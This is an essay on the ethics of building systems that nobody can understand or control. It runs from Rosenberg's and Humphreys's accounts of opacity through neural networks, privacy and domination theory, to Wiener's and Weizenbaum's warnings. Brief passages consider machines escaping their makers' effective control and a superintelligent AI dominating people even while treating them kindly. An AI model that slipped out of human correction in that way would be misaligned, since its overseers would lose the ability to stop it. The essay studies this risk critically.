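# Systems Too Complex to Understand or Control, and the Ethics of Building Them

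## What it means to understand and to control a system

Since the 1960s, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether people should build and depend on systems that even their makers cannot understand or reliably control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the problem for computers in a 1960 paper. The argument has since extended to business software, automated trading, weapons and, above all, the neural networks behind current artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that people should not build such systems, or at least should not rely on them. Others think people can live with them, as they already live with much they cannot explain. A third group holds that people choose this incomprehensibility and remain responsible for it.

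This disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts, but much of it comes from writers using "understand" and "control" to mean quite different things.

### Comprehensible to whom, and for what

*Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Ronni Rosenberg's 1980 master's thesis at MIT, was an early attempt to define what it means to understand a system. Rosenberg's larger worry was that people were coming to trust systems they did not understand. The thesis begins by arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on the context in which someone uses it and the standards by which they judge it, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system alone. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it daily but obscure to the systems analysts who try to modify it.

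The clerk and the analyst need not disagree, because they need to know different things. The clerk has to know what will happen after typing in a name and a date, while the analyst has to know what else will change if one piece of the program changes. So a system is comprehensible if particular people can explain and predict its behaviour well enough for a particular purpose, and we can't say whether it is comprehensible without specifying both the people and the purpose.

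Even a huge program can be understandable. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, which solved problems in integral calculus. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew the mathematics, so they could recognise a wrong answer. However, a user who understands a system through its theory may see that something has gone wrong and still have no idea how to repair the code.

The opposite case was a computer system that the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers discovered that no complete set of rules governed banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, often case by case, so the designers had to create rules where none had existed. Rosenberg warned that when a system of this kind has no well-formed theory behind it, its users may end up depending on a patched-together account of their own work that is entirely unclear to them.

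If a system's comprehensibility is judged relative to a purpose, that purpose has to be the one for which people depend on the system. Otherwise, anyone could call a system comprehensible by picking an undemanding purpose. Rosenberg thought that a military command system probably called for stricter standards than an airline reservation system, and that a person might know a system well enough to trust it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it.

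The point also applies to newer machines. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) is about reliabilism, the view that a good record justifies trust in a method even if no one can follow its steps. The paper discusses a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious.

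### Opacity and where it comes from

Philosophers usually discuss these matters as opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definitions. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

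Ordinary opacity is common and often temporary. A student may find a proof opaque at first and understand it a few days later. Essential opacity comes from the limits of human memory, speed and lifespan. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, such as climate simulations, in which no human being can examine and justify every calculation from the initial equations to the final forecast. He regarded this as new in the history of science and dated it to the 1940s, when electronic computers first automated the steps from theory to application.

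The problem with this definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, pointed out that one can divide the same computation into steps in many ways. If each step is large, such as the state of the simulated climate on a given date, the steps plainly matter, but there are few enough that a scientist can know how each came out, so the simulation isn't opaque. If each step is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition matters, since scientists happily use instruments without knowing every detail of how they work. To repair the definition, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed that a process is opaque when no one can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart found this too narrow and suggested that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

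Treating opacity as a matter of degree suits most practical questions, because few systems are completely opaque or completely transparent. But it obscures Humphreys's distinction between what is hard to know and what is impossible to know, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend ten years trying to explain a system.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell asked what makes machine learning opaque. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out her three answers. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps the training data or the algorithm to itself. The second is lack of skill, when a user could inspect the system but doesn't have the technical knowledge to understand it. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and what Burrell called "human-scale reasoning".

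As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) emphasises, Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because they need different remedies. A disclosure law can deal with secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing skill. Neither does much about the mismatch, which remains a problem even for the system's own engineers with access to every file.

### Four claims that sound alike

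When people say that "no one understands" a system, they may mean any of the following:

- no single person understands the whole of it;
- no group of people does, even by pooling what its members know;
- no one understands what it is doing in time to act;
- no one ever could, however long they had.

Writers slide from one meaning of "no one understands it" to another, usually from the mild to the alarming. The Seattle Times reported in *The quest for simplicity* (1983) that no single person knew how to design or build the Boeing 757, then a new aircraft with about 3 million parts and 130 on-board microprocessors. Yet Phil Condit, who had directed engineering on the programme, estimated that 50 to 100 hand-picked engineers would together know enough to design one, though he said this might be too low. A manufacturing director thought that 50 of his supervisors would together know enough to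 build one. So a group can understand an airliner even though no individual understands all of it, and pilots understand it well enough to fly it.

An operating system, the program that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs, is a slightly harder case. Computer scientists who talked to Rosenberg about incomprehensible systems often gave large operating systems as an example. Rosenberg wrote that so many people work on a large system for so long that, by the time it is complete, no person or small group can be said to understand it. That is hard to dispute. Rosenberg also made the stronger claim that no group at all understands such a system well enough to guarantee its reliability, partly because the team that maintains it is no longer the team that designed it. This claim is less clear, because people wrote the code and an engineer with a question about one part can read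 that part. But a succession of teams can lose knowledge of how the parts affect one another, and how much they have lost will differ from one system to the next.

When an explanation arrives also matters, because one that comes a month late may help an accident investigator but be useless to an operator. The engineers who together understand an airliner's design are not in the cockpit, so there may be minutes when nobody in a position to act understands what the aircraft is doing. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give high-frequency trading as a case where no human is fast enough to intervene. They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which developers retrain a machine-learning system every few weeks or months and a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

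The remaining claim is that no one could ever understand the system. Humphreys distinguished this from divided labour. When a large team produces a proof, someone can vouch for each piece. In a simulation, no person or group can in practice reproduce the computation, so no one can vouch for some stretches of it from direct inspection. But Humphreys accepted that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the model's equations. Some claims that a system can never be understood are therefore about the current state of mathematics. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle, and they count systems whose underlying mathematics or natural laws are not yet known as opaque in principle. Strictly, those systems belong with the ones no one understands at present.

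The designs of airliners and operating systems are not beyond human understanding in this last sense, since people worked them out in pieces they could grasp. No one could follow every instruction an operating system executes in an hour, which is Beisbart's problem again, but for most purposes nobody needs to.

### Control

Control here means the ability both to notice in time that a system is going wrong and to change what it does. A person can have either ability without the other.

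A case from Wood and Rebera shows this. A security service uses a recognition program to flag possible threats, and the program flags someone who is unarmed. An officer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. The officer may not know why the program made the mistake, but has both the information and the power to keep it from harming anyone. Now suppose that engineers put the same program into a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, out of radio range. A soldier nearby might see that it is about to attack the wrong person but be unable to stop it. Or suppose that the radio link works and the operator has a stop button, but the screen shows only the word "threat". The operator could stop the attack but has no information that would give a reason to do so.

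Putting a person "in the loop", so that a system needs human approval at each stage, therefore does not by itself provide control. Wood and Rebera list several ways it can fail: the person may be unable to monitor all the relevant steps, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too readily. The definition does not mention understanding how the system works. A definition should leave open whether people can keep control for long without such understanding, because that is a substantive question.

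### How a neural network comes to be opaque

A programmer writes ordinary software as a series of instructions. Engineers *train* a neural network instead: its behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure adjusts. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the basic method in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Take a program that labels pictures of animals. The network consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Leaving aside a constant term, each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, giving the output σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Engineers choose the layout and a method for setting the initial weights. For each training picture x with correct label y (coded as a number), a "loss function" measures how far the network's answer f(x) is from y, for instance as (y − f(x))².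 The procedure repeatedly alters the weights a little to reduce the average loss. Finally, the engineers test the network on pictures it was not trained on. Nobody writes a rule for telling a dog from a cat. Anyone with access to the finished weights can read them and repeat the arithmetic, but the arithmetic does not explain why these numbers pick out dogs, because no particular weight has to correspond to an ear or a tail. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such networks as structurally transparent and attributes the difficulty to the features they learn, which people cannot readily interpret.

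Scale makes a system harder to understand. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), and full access to them may not reveal what caused a particular output. Having simple components doesn't help much either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that each artificial neuron obeys plain mathematical rules, but that predicting from those rules what abilities will appear as a network grows is practically impossible.

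Neural networks differ from the simulations that Humphreys first wrote about. A climate scientist cannot check every calculation in a simulation but does know which equations the calculations are meant to solve. With a neural network, people may not know what an intermediate result stands for. Humphreys later called this "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts how he and Ramón Alvarado asked, but did not answer, whether some of these representations, which match no familiar concept in language, might be permanently unknowable.

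The training process is obscure too. Designers with full access to it may still not understand how a network learned what it did, a problem Stein and Raidl call "learning opacity". They trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the initial weights can lead to very different results, much as a slight nudge decides which way a ball rolls off the ridge of a roof. Training also involves feedback, since each adjustment starts from the weights that earlier adjustments produced. Finally, it is sensitive to the training data. Removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their caution seems right, because they identify obstacles to understanding but don't prove that no one could overcome them.

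*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points to mathematical results that help explain why networks often perform better on new cases after training on more data, and to others showing that a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions. These results concern networks in general, so they are of limited use to someone who wants to know why a particular network gave a particular answer. Condit could say roughly how many engineers it would take to assemble the missing knowledge about the Boeing 757. No comparable estimate is available for a large neural network, because its engineers never worked out the contents of its weights.

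## How this concern differs from privacy and freedom

Most public argument about computers and power has been about privacy and freedom, and both subjects have developed theories. Those theories explain much of what goes wrong when an organisation uses a computer to make a decision about a person. They are much less useful when nobody, including the organisation, can say why the computer produced that decision.

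### What theories of privacy and freedom protect

In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, call Westin perhaps the most influential architect of the idea that the law should give people control over their own data. Many privacy laws follow this idea. American ones typically let people see the data an organisation holds about them and correct mistakes. European ones add rights to have data deleted and to refuse some automated decisions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) lists other recognised senses of privacy alongside control over information, such as a right to secrecy and a right "to be let alone".

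At least two rival definitions of freedom matter here. By the one Isaiah Berlin made standard, a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs what they could otherwise do. Philip Pettit and other "republican" philosophers object that this would make a slave free if the master happened never to interfere. They define freedom as the absence of domination, which means subjection to a power that can interfere in one's life at will, whether or not it does. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a power interferes when it removes one of a person's options, replaces it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions dominates them in this respect even while letting everyone speak, because they speak by the employer's permission.

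The republican view explains why surveillance might be wrong even if the watchers do nothing with what they learn. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its mass collection of communications. The British foreign secretary, William Hague, said that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. The historian Quentin Skinner disagreed in Marshall and Skinner's interview from that time. He said that reading someone's emails violates their privacy, but that they have already lost their liberty if another person has the power to read those emails and use them at will.

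All these theories attribute the wrong to a person or organisation that knows something or holds a power, acts or might act on purpose, and could stop. Pettit explicitly says that a dominator must be an agent and must be aware of having the means to interfere. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates the role of purpose with the example of a train seat. If I take your favourite seat without knowing it is your favourite, I have interfered with your plans but done you no injustice. Privacy fits this description a little less well, since a careless clerk can violate someone's privacy by leaving a file on a bus, though even then somebody had the file and could have locked it up.

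The usual remedies assume there is another party whom the law can require to ask permission, to stop, or to answer to a court. Skinner's conditions for tolerable surveillance were that people know in advance what the state watches, why, and what penalties may follow, and that the watchers answer to Parliament. Meeting these conditions requires somebody who can explain why the state is watching.

### Dyson on the NSA

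The historian of science George Dyson (2013) responded to Snowden's leaks in *NSA*, an essay for a German newspaper. He thought the matter was "much bigger" than how to weigh national security against the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In his view, people had to decide whether human or machine intelligence would get the upper hand.

Dyson's best evidence was the NSA's legal defence of bulk collection. The agency argued that machines, not people, were viewing the data, so legally nobody was reading it. This defence has some force if privacy is about what other people learn, but Dyson thought the absence of a human reader should itself be cause for alarm.

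The essay says that programs tracking the links between people, words and searches only have to produce a reasonable guess at what someone is thinking. It says the United States was already linking suspects to dangerous ideas and authorising drone strikes where the links seemed strong enough. Dyson expected that the government would next be tempted to go after the ideas themselves. He objected that no system could reliably separate dangerous ideas from original ones that merely look suspicious, so a state that protected itself this way would also suppress new thought. He based this on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine in advance what every program will do. His conclusion seems plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it, because the proof is about programs and Dyson extends it to ideas only by analogy.

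Dyson proposed a rather mild remedy, which was to end the secrecy but keep the computers running. British police use security cameras openly under rules settled in court, and a global store of internet data might be acceptable on similar terms. His precedent was Corona, a secret American satellite programme that began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in 1960. Its civilian descendant is Google Earth, which anyone can use.

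Openness would deal with secrecy, but publishing a program won't make it predictable if, as Dyson himself argued, nobody can tell in general what a program will do except by running it. The Corona comparison hides this difficulty because people can understand a declassified photograph of an airfield by looking at it, unlike a published table of statistical weights linking millions of people to "dangerousness."

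Openness could still help with control. A court with access to the program's output could count how many of the people it flagged turned out to be harmless, and order the agency to stop using the program. But the court would learn only about mistakes that come to light, such as a wrongly accused traveller, and not about an essay that someone decided not to write. Dyson may have sensed that openness had limits, because he went much further for autonomous weapons and code used as a weapon, and proposed giving them up, unilaterally if necessary.

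*Carr Responds to Dyson* (2013) extended the argument to business. Carr argued that internet companies' secrecy deserved the same scrutiny, because the NSA relied on infrastructure the companies had built to monitor their customers. His example was a log of searches by more than half a million members, which America Online released to researchers in 2006 with numbers in place of names. Within hours, reporters identified one woman from her searches, and she told them the log was her "whole personal life."

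Carr was right about the companies, but the reply turns the discussion back to privacy. He wanted to know what data companies collect, how they use it and who they share it with. A company could answer those questions truthfully without understanding why its software ranks one customer above another.

### From Big Brother to the insurer

People who write about surveillance often invoke Big Brother from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a state watches everyone in order to control them. In 2001 Daniel Solove argued that Franz Kafka's *The Trial* was a better guide to the harm that computer databases do. Two officials tell Josef K. that he is under arrest but not why, which they don't know themselves. A court has a file on him and is making decisions about him, and he learns almost nothing about either. K. is harmed by indifference and arbitrary error rather than by purposeful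 surveillance, and kinder officials would not improve his situation.

The Kafka comparison involves both concerns. K. has no say over his file, which is a privacy problem, but much of what is frightening is that the people carrying out the process can't explain it. Solove and Hartzog argue that privacy law will not help much by giving individuals more control over their data when the system around them makes them powerless, and that people given such control tend to hand it straight back. They would rather the law restrict what organisations may do. This requires regulators to know what the organisations' systems do, which is harder if the organisations don't know either.

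The ACLU of Texas, a civil liberties group, takes the story further by imagining a man who telephones his insurer to ask why it has cancelled his policy. The representative says that he is an unacceptable risk and that she can't tell him what information led to this. When he demands a manager, she explains that she literally can't tell him, because "we do not know ourselves." Perhaps the computer has found that 38-year-olds who play soccer, like science fiction and French cooking, and match 114 other variables are bad risks. The correlation may be correct, but that would not make it fair. A reader of Kafka's novel can suppose that some higher official knows the charge, but no one at this insurer knows the reason for the cancellation.

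In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes a "hiddenness concern", that organisations collect and use our data covertly and without consent, from an "opacity concern", that their systems work in ways human reason can't follow. He says the opacity concern is about the legitimacy of public decisions, not privacy. A decision is legitimate if those who make it have the right to impose it. On the view he favours, legitimacy depends partly on good results and partly on procedure, including whether the people affected can understand a decision and take part in it. So a government could get more accurate decisions from an opaque system and still lose some of its right to enforce them.

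The two concerns usually arise together because systems that nobody can understand tend to run on enormous amounts of personal data. The link between algorithmic government and surveillance is "intimate" but not logical or necessary, according to an essay from the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics.

### When opacity undermines data protection

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that we can settle the privacy problem first and deal with incomprehensible systems later, even if the concerns are distinct.

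Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. In "shallow" opacity, the person affected doesn't know how a system reached its result, but the organisation does or could find out. A bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" may prefer not to say more. In "standard" opacity, the experts don't know either, which is common in machine learning. "Deep" opacity concerns what might be learned from a set of data. Analysts can establish what a particular method reveals about the data today, but not what a future method will reveal or what will emerge when someone combines it with other data. This differs from the essential opacity that Humphreys described, where a person can't survey the steps of a calculation.

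Data protection law depends on judgements that people cannot make when systems are deeply opaque. To give informed consent, people must know at least the main implications of handing over their data. Whoever promises anonymity must know that nobody will be able to undo it, and the America Online log is an example of how such promises fail. Even a request to see "all the data about me" can be met only if someone can tell which data is about the person asking. Müller concludes that large-scale data analysis increases the potential for harm while weakening the means of preventing it.

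I think this holds for anonymity but is less decisive for consent. Patients agree to operations without knowing everything that may follow, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from using data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Somebody could give reasonably informed consent to one narrow use, but they couldn't judge the risk that an organisation would ignore the limit or that someone would steal the data.

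There is also a partial technical remedy, which Müller describes. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have some embarrassing trait. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads, but on tails gives a random yes or no. If a share *p* of people have the trait, the share who say yes will be about

*q* = ½*p* + ¼,

because half of them answer truthfully and half of the rest say yes by chance. The researchers can then work out that *p* = 2*q* − ½. If 40 per cent say yes, about 30 per cent have the trait, yet no individual's "yes" proves anything. This is a simple form of *differential privacy*, which adds calculated noise to data so that it is useful about groups but reveals little about any one person. It makes a real difference to privacy. It makes none to whether anyone understands a system that engineers later build from the results.

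### One refusal, four ways

Suppose, for example, that an insurer turns down a woman's application for home insurance. The insurer may or may not have collected information about her without her knowledge, and its staff may or may not be able to explain the refusal.

| | Staff can explain the refusal | No one can explain the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched** | The insurer bought her phone's location records and refuses anyone who spends over 100 nights a year away, because empty houses attract burglars. | The insurer bought records of her movements, purchases and messages. A model trained on millions of such records rated her a bad risk. |
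| **Not watched** | The application form asked how many nights the house stands empty. She answered 120, and the published limit is 100. | She answered twenty relevant questions on a form. A model rated her a bad risk on those answers alone. |

The insurer that bought her location records has violated her privacy in Westin's sense. But once she finds out, she knows what to object to. She can say that it should not have tracked her phone, or that her sister lives in the house when she is away. Under the published limit, she may have no complaint at all. Even if she thinks 100 nights is too strict, she can check the count, spend more time at home, or try an insurer with a different rule. If the insurer both tracked her and can't explain its decision, as in the ACLU's telephone call, she has two complaints, and fixing the first would not necessarily fix the second.

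The remaining case, in which an insurer uses a model to assess a woman's form and refuses her, tests that. In the version most favourable to the insurer, she gave every answer willingly, and the company uses her answers for nothing else and deletes them afterwards. It trained the model on data protected in the way just described. Its managers are honest, and a regulator supervises them. Privacy is perfect and no one is abusing any power, but when she asks why the company refused her, nobody knows the reason.

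The main problem here is that no one can tell whether the refusal was a mistake. All her answers are accurate, so her file contains no error to find. The insurer can show that its model predicts claims well on average, but that doesn't settle whether it was right about her. The company may never learn, because people it turns away don't make claims that it could compare with the prediction. She also doesn't know what to change before applying again. Müller observes that when people ask "why?" about such a decision, they want a justification, not just a list of causes. The insurer's only justification is the model's general record, and critics and defenders of opaque systems disagree mainly about how much weight such a record deserves.

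A decision isn't wrong in this way just because it was made without a personal reason. If the insurer had more applicants than it could cover and drew lots, the woman could be turned down for no reason to do with her or her house. But everybody would understand what had happened, and an inspector could check that the draw was fair.

Her legal rights don't help much either. She gave valid consent to the use of her answers, but couldn't have known what the insurer would infer from them. The right of access only gets her a copy of the form she filled in, and the right to correct errors doesn't help because there are none. The GDPR also provides for a "right to explanation", though Müller notes that lawyers dispute how far it goes and whether anyone can enforce it. Even on the broadest reading of that right, the company couldn't comply, because it has no explanation to give.

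The insurer could instead run the model again with altered answers and tell her that she would have been accepted with a newer roof. That may be all she needs to get insured, but it doesn't tell her whether the roof should have mattered so much. She can also ask for a person to decide, which the GDPR allows for in some cases, and this is probably her best option. An underwriter could ignore the model and judge the application afresh. But that replaces the model's decision without reviewing it, and Solove and Hartzog doubt that adding a human improves automated decisions in many contexts, citing research on people's tendency to defer to the machine.

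One objection is that opacity is not itself the wrong here. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues against Danaher that opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of obligations owed to them. The insurance example seems to support this. If the same model recommended films, hardly anyone would mind not knowing how it worked. The refusal matters because the woman needs insurance and is owed a way to contest a mistake. The wrong then depends on the stakes, but it still isn't a privacy problem.

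### The owners

Many critics would say that the favourable version of the example leaves out everything important, since real insurers have shareholders. Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes businesses that profit from collecting and exploiting personal data, sees the threat as coming from the companies that hold this power. Skinner agrees in *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian* (Biały and Skinner), arguing that technology companies hold information about people for undisclosed purposes, and that their promise never to use it against anyone's interests does not help because they remain free to break it. Hamilton likewise treats algorithms as tools that companies and their executives use to influence people who can't hold them to account.

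This reply is right about many actual cases. Much of what companies present as mysterious about their algorithms is shallow opacity in Müller's sense, and a firm with something to hide has good reason to let customers think that no one can understand the computer. Owners also decide whether to use an opaque system. If the insurer's managers picked a model no one could understand because it was slightly more profitable than a simple one, their interests explain why the woman can't get an answer.

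But an explanation of how the problem arose doesn't show that better owners would eliminate it. Suppose the policyholders owned the insurer, elected its managers, and chose the model to keep their own premiums down. They would have no outside shareholders to blame, but a member whom the company refused to renew still couldn't find out why. Regulators who want to deal with both problems need rules about who controls such systems and which decisions an organisation may base on something it can't explain.

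### Domination without a dominator

On Pettit's account, domination requires a dominator, so a republican would find it hard to describe the remaining concern as domination. The woman's plans do depend on something she cannot influence or challenge, and in that respect her position seems similar to that of the employee who speaks by permission.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, take this as good news. They argue that a police officer or an immigration official with discretion has power over the people who come before them, whereas an automated system has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone, and nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood. They conclude that republicans should want governments to automate many official decisions, provided that citizens have equal influence over the system and can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only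 to factors everyone can accept as relevant. Otherwise, like a bank's loan program that only the bankers control, it will transmit the will of its creators. They also expect people to be able to anticipate decisions if the system is "sufficiently transparent". An insurer with a published 100-night limit could meet these conditions. An insurer with an inexplicable model probably couldn't, since nobody can check which factors the model gives weight to. So their argument mainly supports automation that people understand.

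Other philosophers think domination can exist without a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram report an example from Dorothea Gädeke, in which an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society could overpower both men and women. Gädeke says the men are not dominated, because the law would punish an attack on them, but the women are dominated by laws and norms that deny them the same standing, whether or not a mugger turns up. Pettit disagrees and thinks a mugger with a passing opportunity can dominate someone. In the political science thesis *Taming the Machine*, Yang considers whether bureaucracy might also be a form of "agent-less domination".

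A system could also become an agent itself. For Pettit, an agent is anything that reliably achieves some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A model that outputs a risk score hardly qualifies, while a program that makes and revises its own plans comes closer. To dominate anyone, though, the program would also have to be aware of its power. *Friendly AI will still be our master* applies Pettit's theory to a machine far more intelligent than people and argues that it would make them unfree even if it treated them kindly, just as a pet with a kind owner is unfree. This worry is about a machine's power over people and would remain even if they understood the machine perfectly.

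For the insurance case, it seems better to keep Pettit's definition and accept that it doesn't cover everything. The insurer is an agent and knows it could override the model. If nobody holds the insurer to account, it dominates its applicants, and it would do so even if it used a transparent rule. A regulator that holds the insurer to account ends the domination, but the refusal remains as inexplicable as before.

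Suppose, finally, that a dozen insurers have each bought the same model from one supplier, unaware that the others have too. The woman applies to all of them and all refuse. Pettit allows that a group can dominate someone, as when every customer in a café is hostile to a newcomer and knows that the rest would back an attack. These insurers have no such knowledge of one another. She can't insure her house anywhere, although nobody decided this and no single person or company has the power to keep her uninsured. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, argue that freedom requires an adequate degree of agency as well as the absence of domination. That describes her loss more accurately, because she can't work out what to do next even though no one dominates her.

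## The case against building what no one understands

The woman whom a dozen insurers refused wanted an explanation afterwards. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was more concerned with the people running a machine, who need to understand it while it is working but may not manage to until it has finished. Later writers have given other reasons not to build such systems, or at least not to depend on them.

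### Understanding that comes too late

In 1960 Wiener argued that people may understand a machine too late to change what it does, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver has time to react to seeing it. He accepted that people can probably comprehend any machine they make "sooner or later", but they might not do so until long after it had completed its task, or even for generations. He was answering people who often dismissed fears about machines by saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, which seemed to mean that human beings could always step in.

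The main example was a checkers program that IBM had developed. In the simplest case, a program of this kind scores each possible move by multiplying features of the position, such as how many pieces it has gained and how freely they can move, by weights and adding the results. It then makes the move with the highest score. The learning version also stopped from time to time to go over past games and work out which weights best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the features but not their weights, and people who played against the machine met tactics they had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is a modest claim, since the programmer could still switch the machine off and losing a game did no harm.

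Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, objected that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, replied that this doesn't mean the programmer fully knows what the instructions will lead to (quoted in Winner, *Autonomous Technology*, 1977).

Wiener used an analogy from neurology to explain why machines that surprise us can be dangerous. People with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they can't stand up because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch won't know when to use it if the machine handles data faster than anyone can follow. For example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

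The bottle factory could be easy to understand. The owner has given the machine an aim, output, that only resembles his own, and he finds out too late. A badly chosen aim would matter much less if he could see its effects and correct it in time. Wiener therefore advised that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He especially worried about machines that would learn to direct a nuclear war. They would have to practise on war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to teach them, and a machine that had learned the wrong rules for winning might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

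He also compared the problem to slavery. He thought slavery was contradictory as well as cruel, because masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. A clever Greek slave, he thought, must often have dominated a duller Roman owner, and machines would likewise become harder to command as they became more capable. His examples don't fully support the comparison, because a slave's interests conflict with the master's, while the checkers program had no interests and the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

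### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Wiener's prediction had come true by the early 1970s, though mainly because of how programs grew rather than their speed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) began with programs that contain a great deal of expert knowledge but rest on explicit theories, such as Dendral in chemistry and Mathlab in mathematics. Unless there is a programming error, someone who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory. But governments and armies were relying on programs, including the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, that had no such theory behind them and were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". Most of the original programmers had left by the time these programs were used.

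Weizenbaum saw two consequences. People were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and they couldn't change those rules, because any substantial alteration to a program that no one understands in detail is likely to stop the whole program working. Some large operating systems had already reached this state. Nobody liked them, but so many people depended on them that they couldn't be scrapped. Unlike Wiener's ataxic patient, who lacks the information needed to act, Weizenbaum's operators might know that something is wrong and still not dare to touch the program.

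The essay's moral argument is about responsibility, which Weizenbaum said had "altogether evaporated". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could then read what was written, imagine its author, work out the author's values, and agree or disagree. The Pentagon's systems had "in a very real sense no authors", so nobody could judge them in this way.

Taken literally, this is false. People wrote the programs, and officials ordered them, paid for them and acted on the results, so later writers have insisted that these people remain responsible. Weizenbaum's narrower point is harder to dismiss. If a rule emerged from years of patching, there may be no one whose reasons explain it, so nobody can defend it or be persuaded that it is mistaken.

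In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give some tasks to computers at all. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarised the book's main theme in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, explained that he set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would not have lived a human life. He feared that patients in computer psychotherapy would come to regard themselves as objects. This objection would apply just as well to a program that everyone understood. Only the book's separate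 advice, to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that no one can entirely foresee, bears on incomprehensible systems.

### From dependence to trust

Thomas Hobbes thought that people have the most certain knowledge of things they have made themselves. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that this is no longer so. Each person knows one or a few things very well and takes the rest of technology on faith, assuming that other specialists know what they are doing and that it all somehow fits together. Winner called this way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". Computers made matters worse by hiding complexity that was once visible. When clerks handled a bank's business on paper, someone had to attend to each step.

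Winner considered the obvious reply that nobody needs to understand plumbing to use a garbage disposal, and that this frees people to do more with their lives. He answered that these busy people are passive, because they have almost no influence over how the systems around them are designed or what they produce. He seems right that they lack influence, but that isn't the same as lacking understanding, since a householder who studied electrical engineering would still have no say over the power grid.

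His example from the First World War shows the connection better. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise under a plan that had been in preparation since 1892. One of the forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetable specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day, Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he ordered the westward advance to stop. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that it couldn't be done. The historian Barbara Tuchman, on whom Winner relied, pointed to evidence that it could have been. Staff officers had worked out every train in the plan, but Wilhelm, the one person with the authority to stop it, didn't know enough to tell whether Moltke was right.

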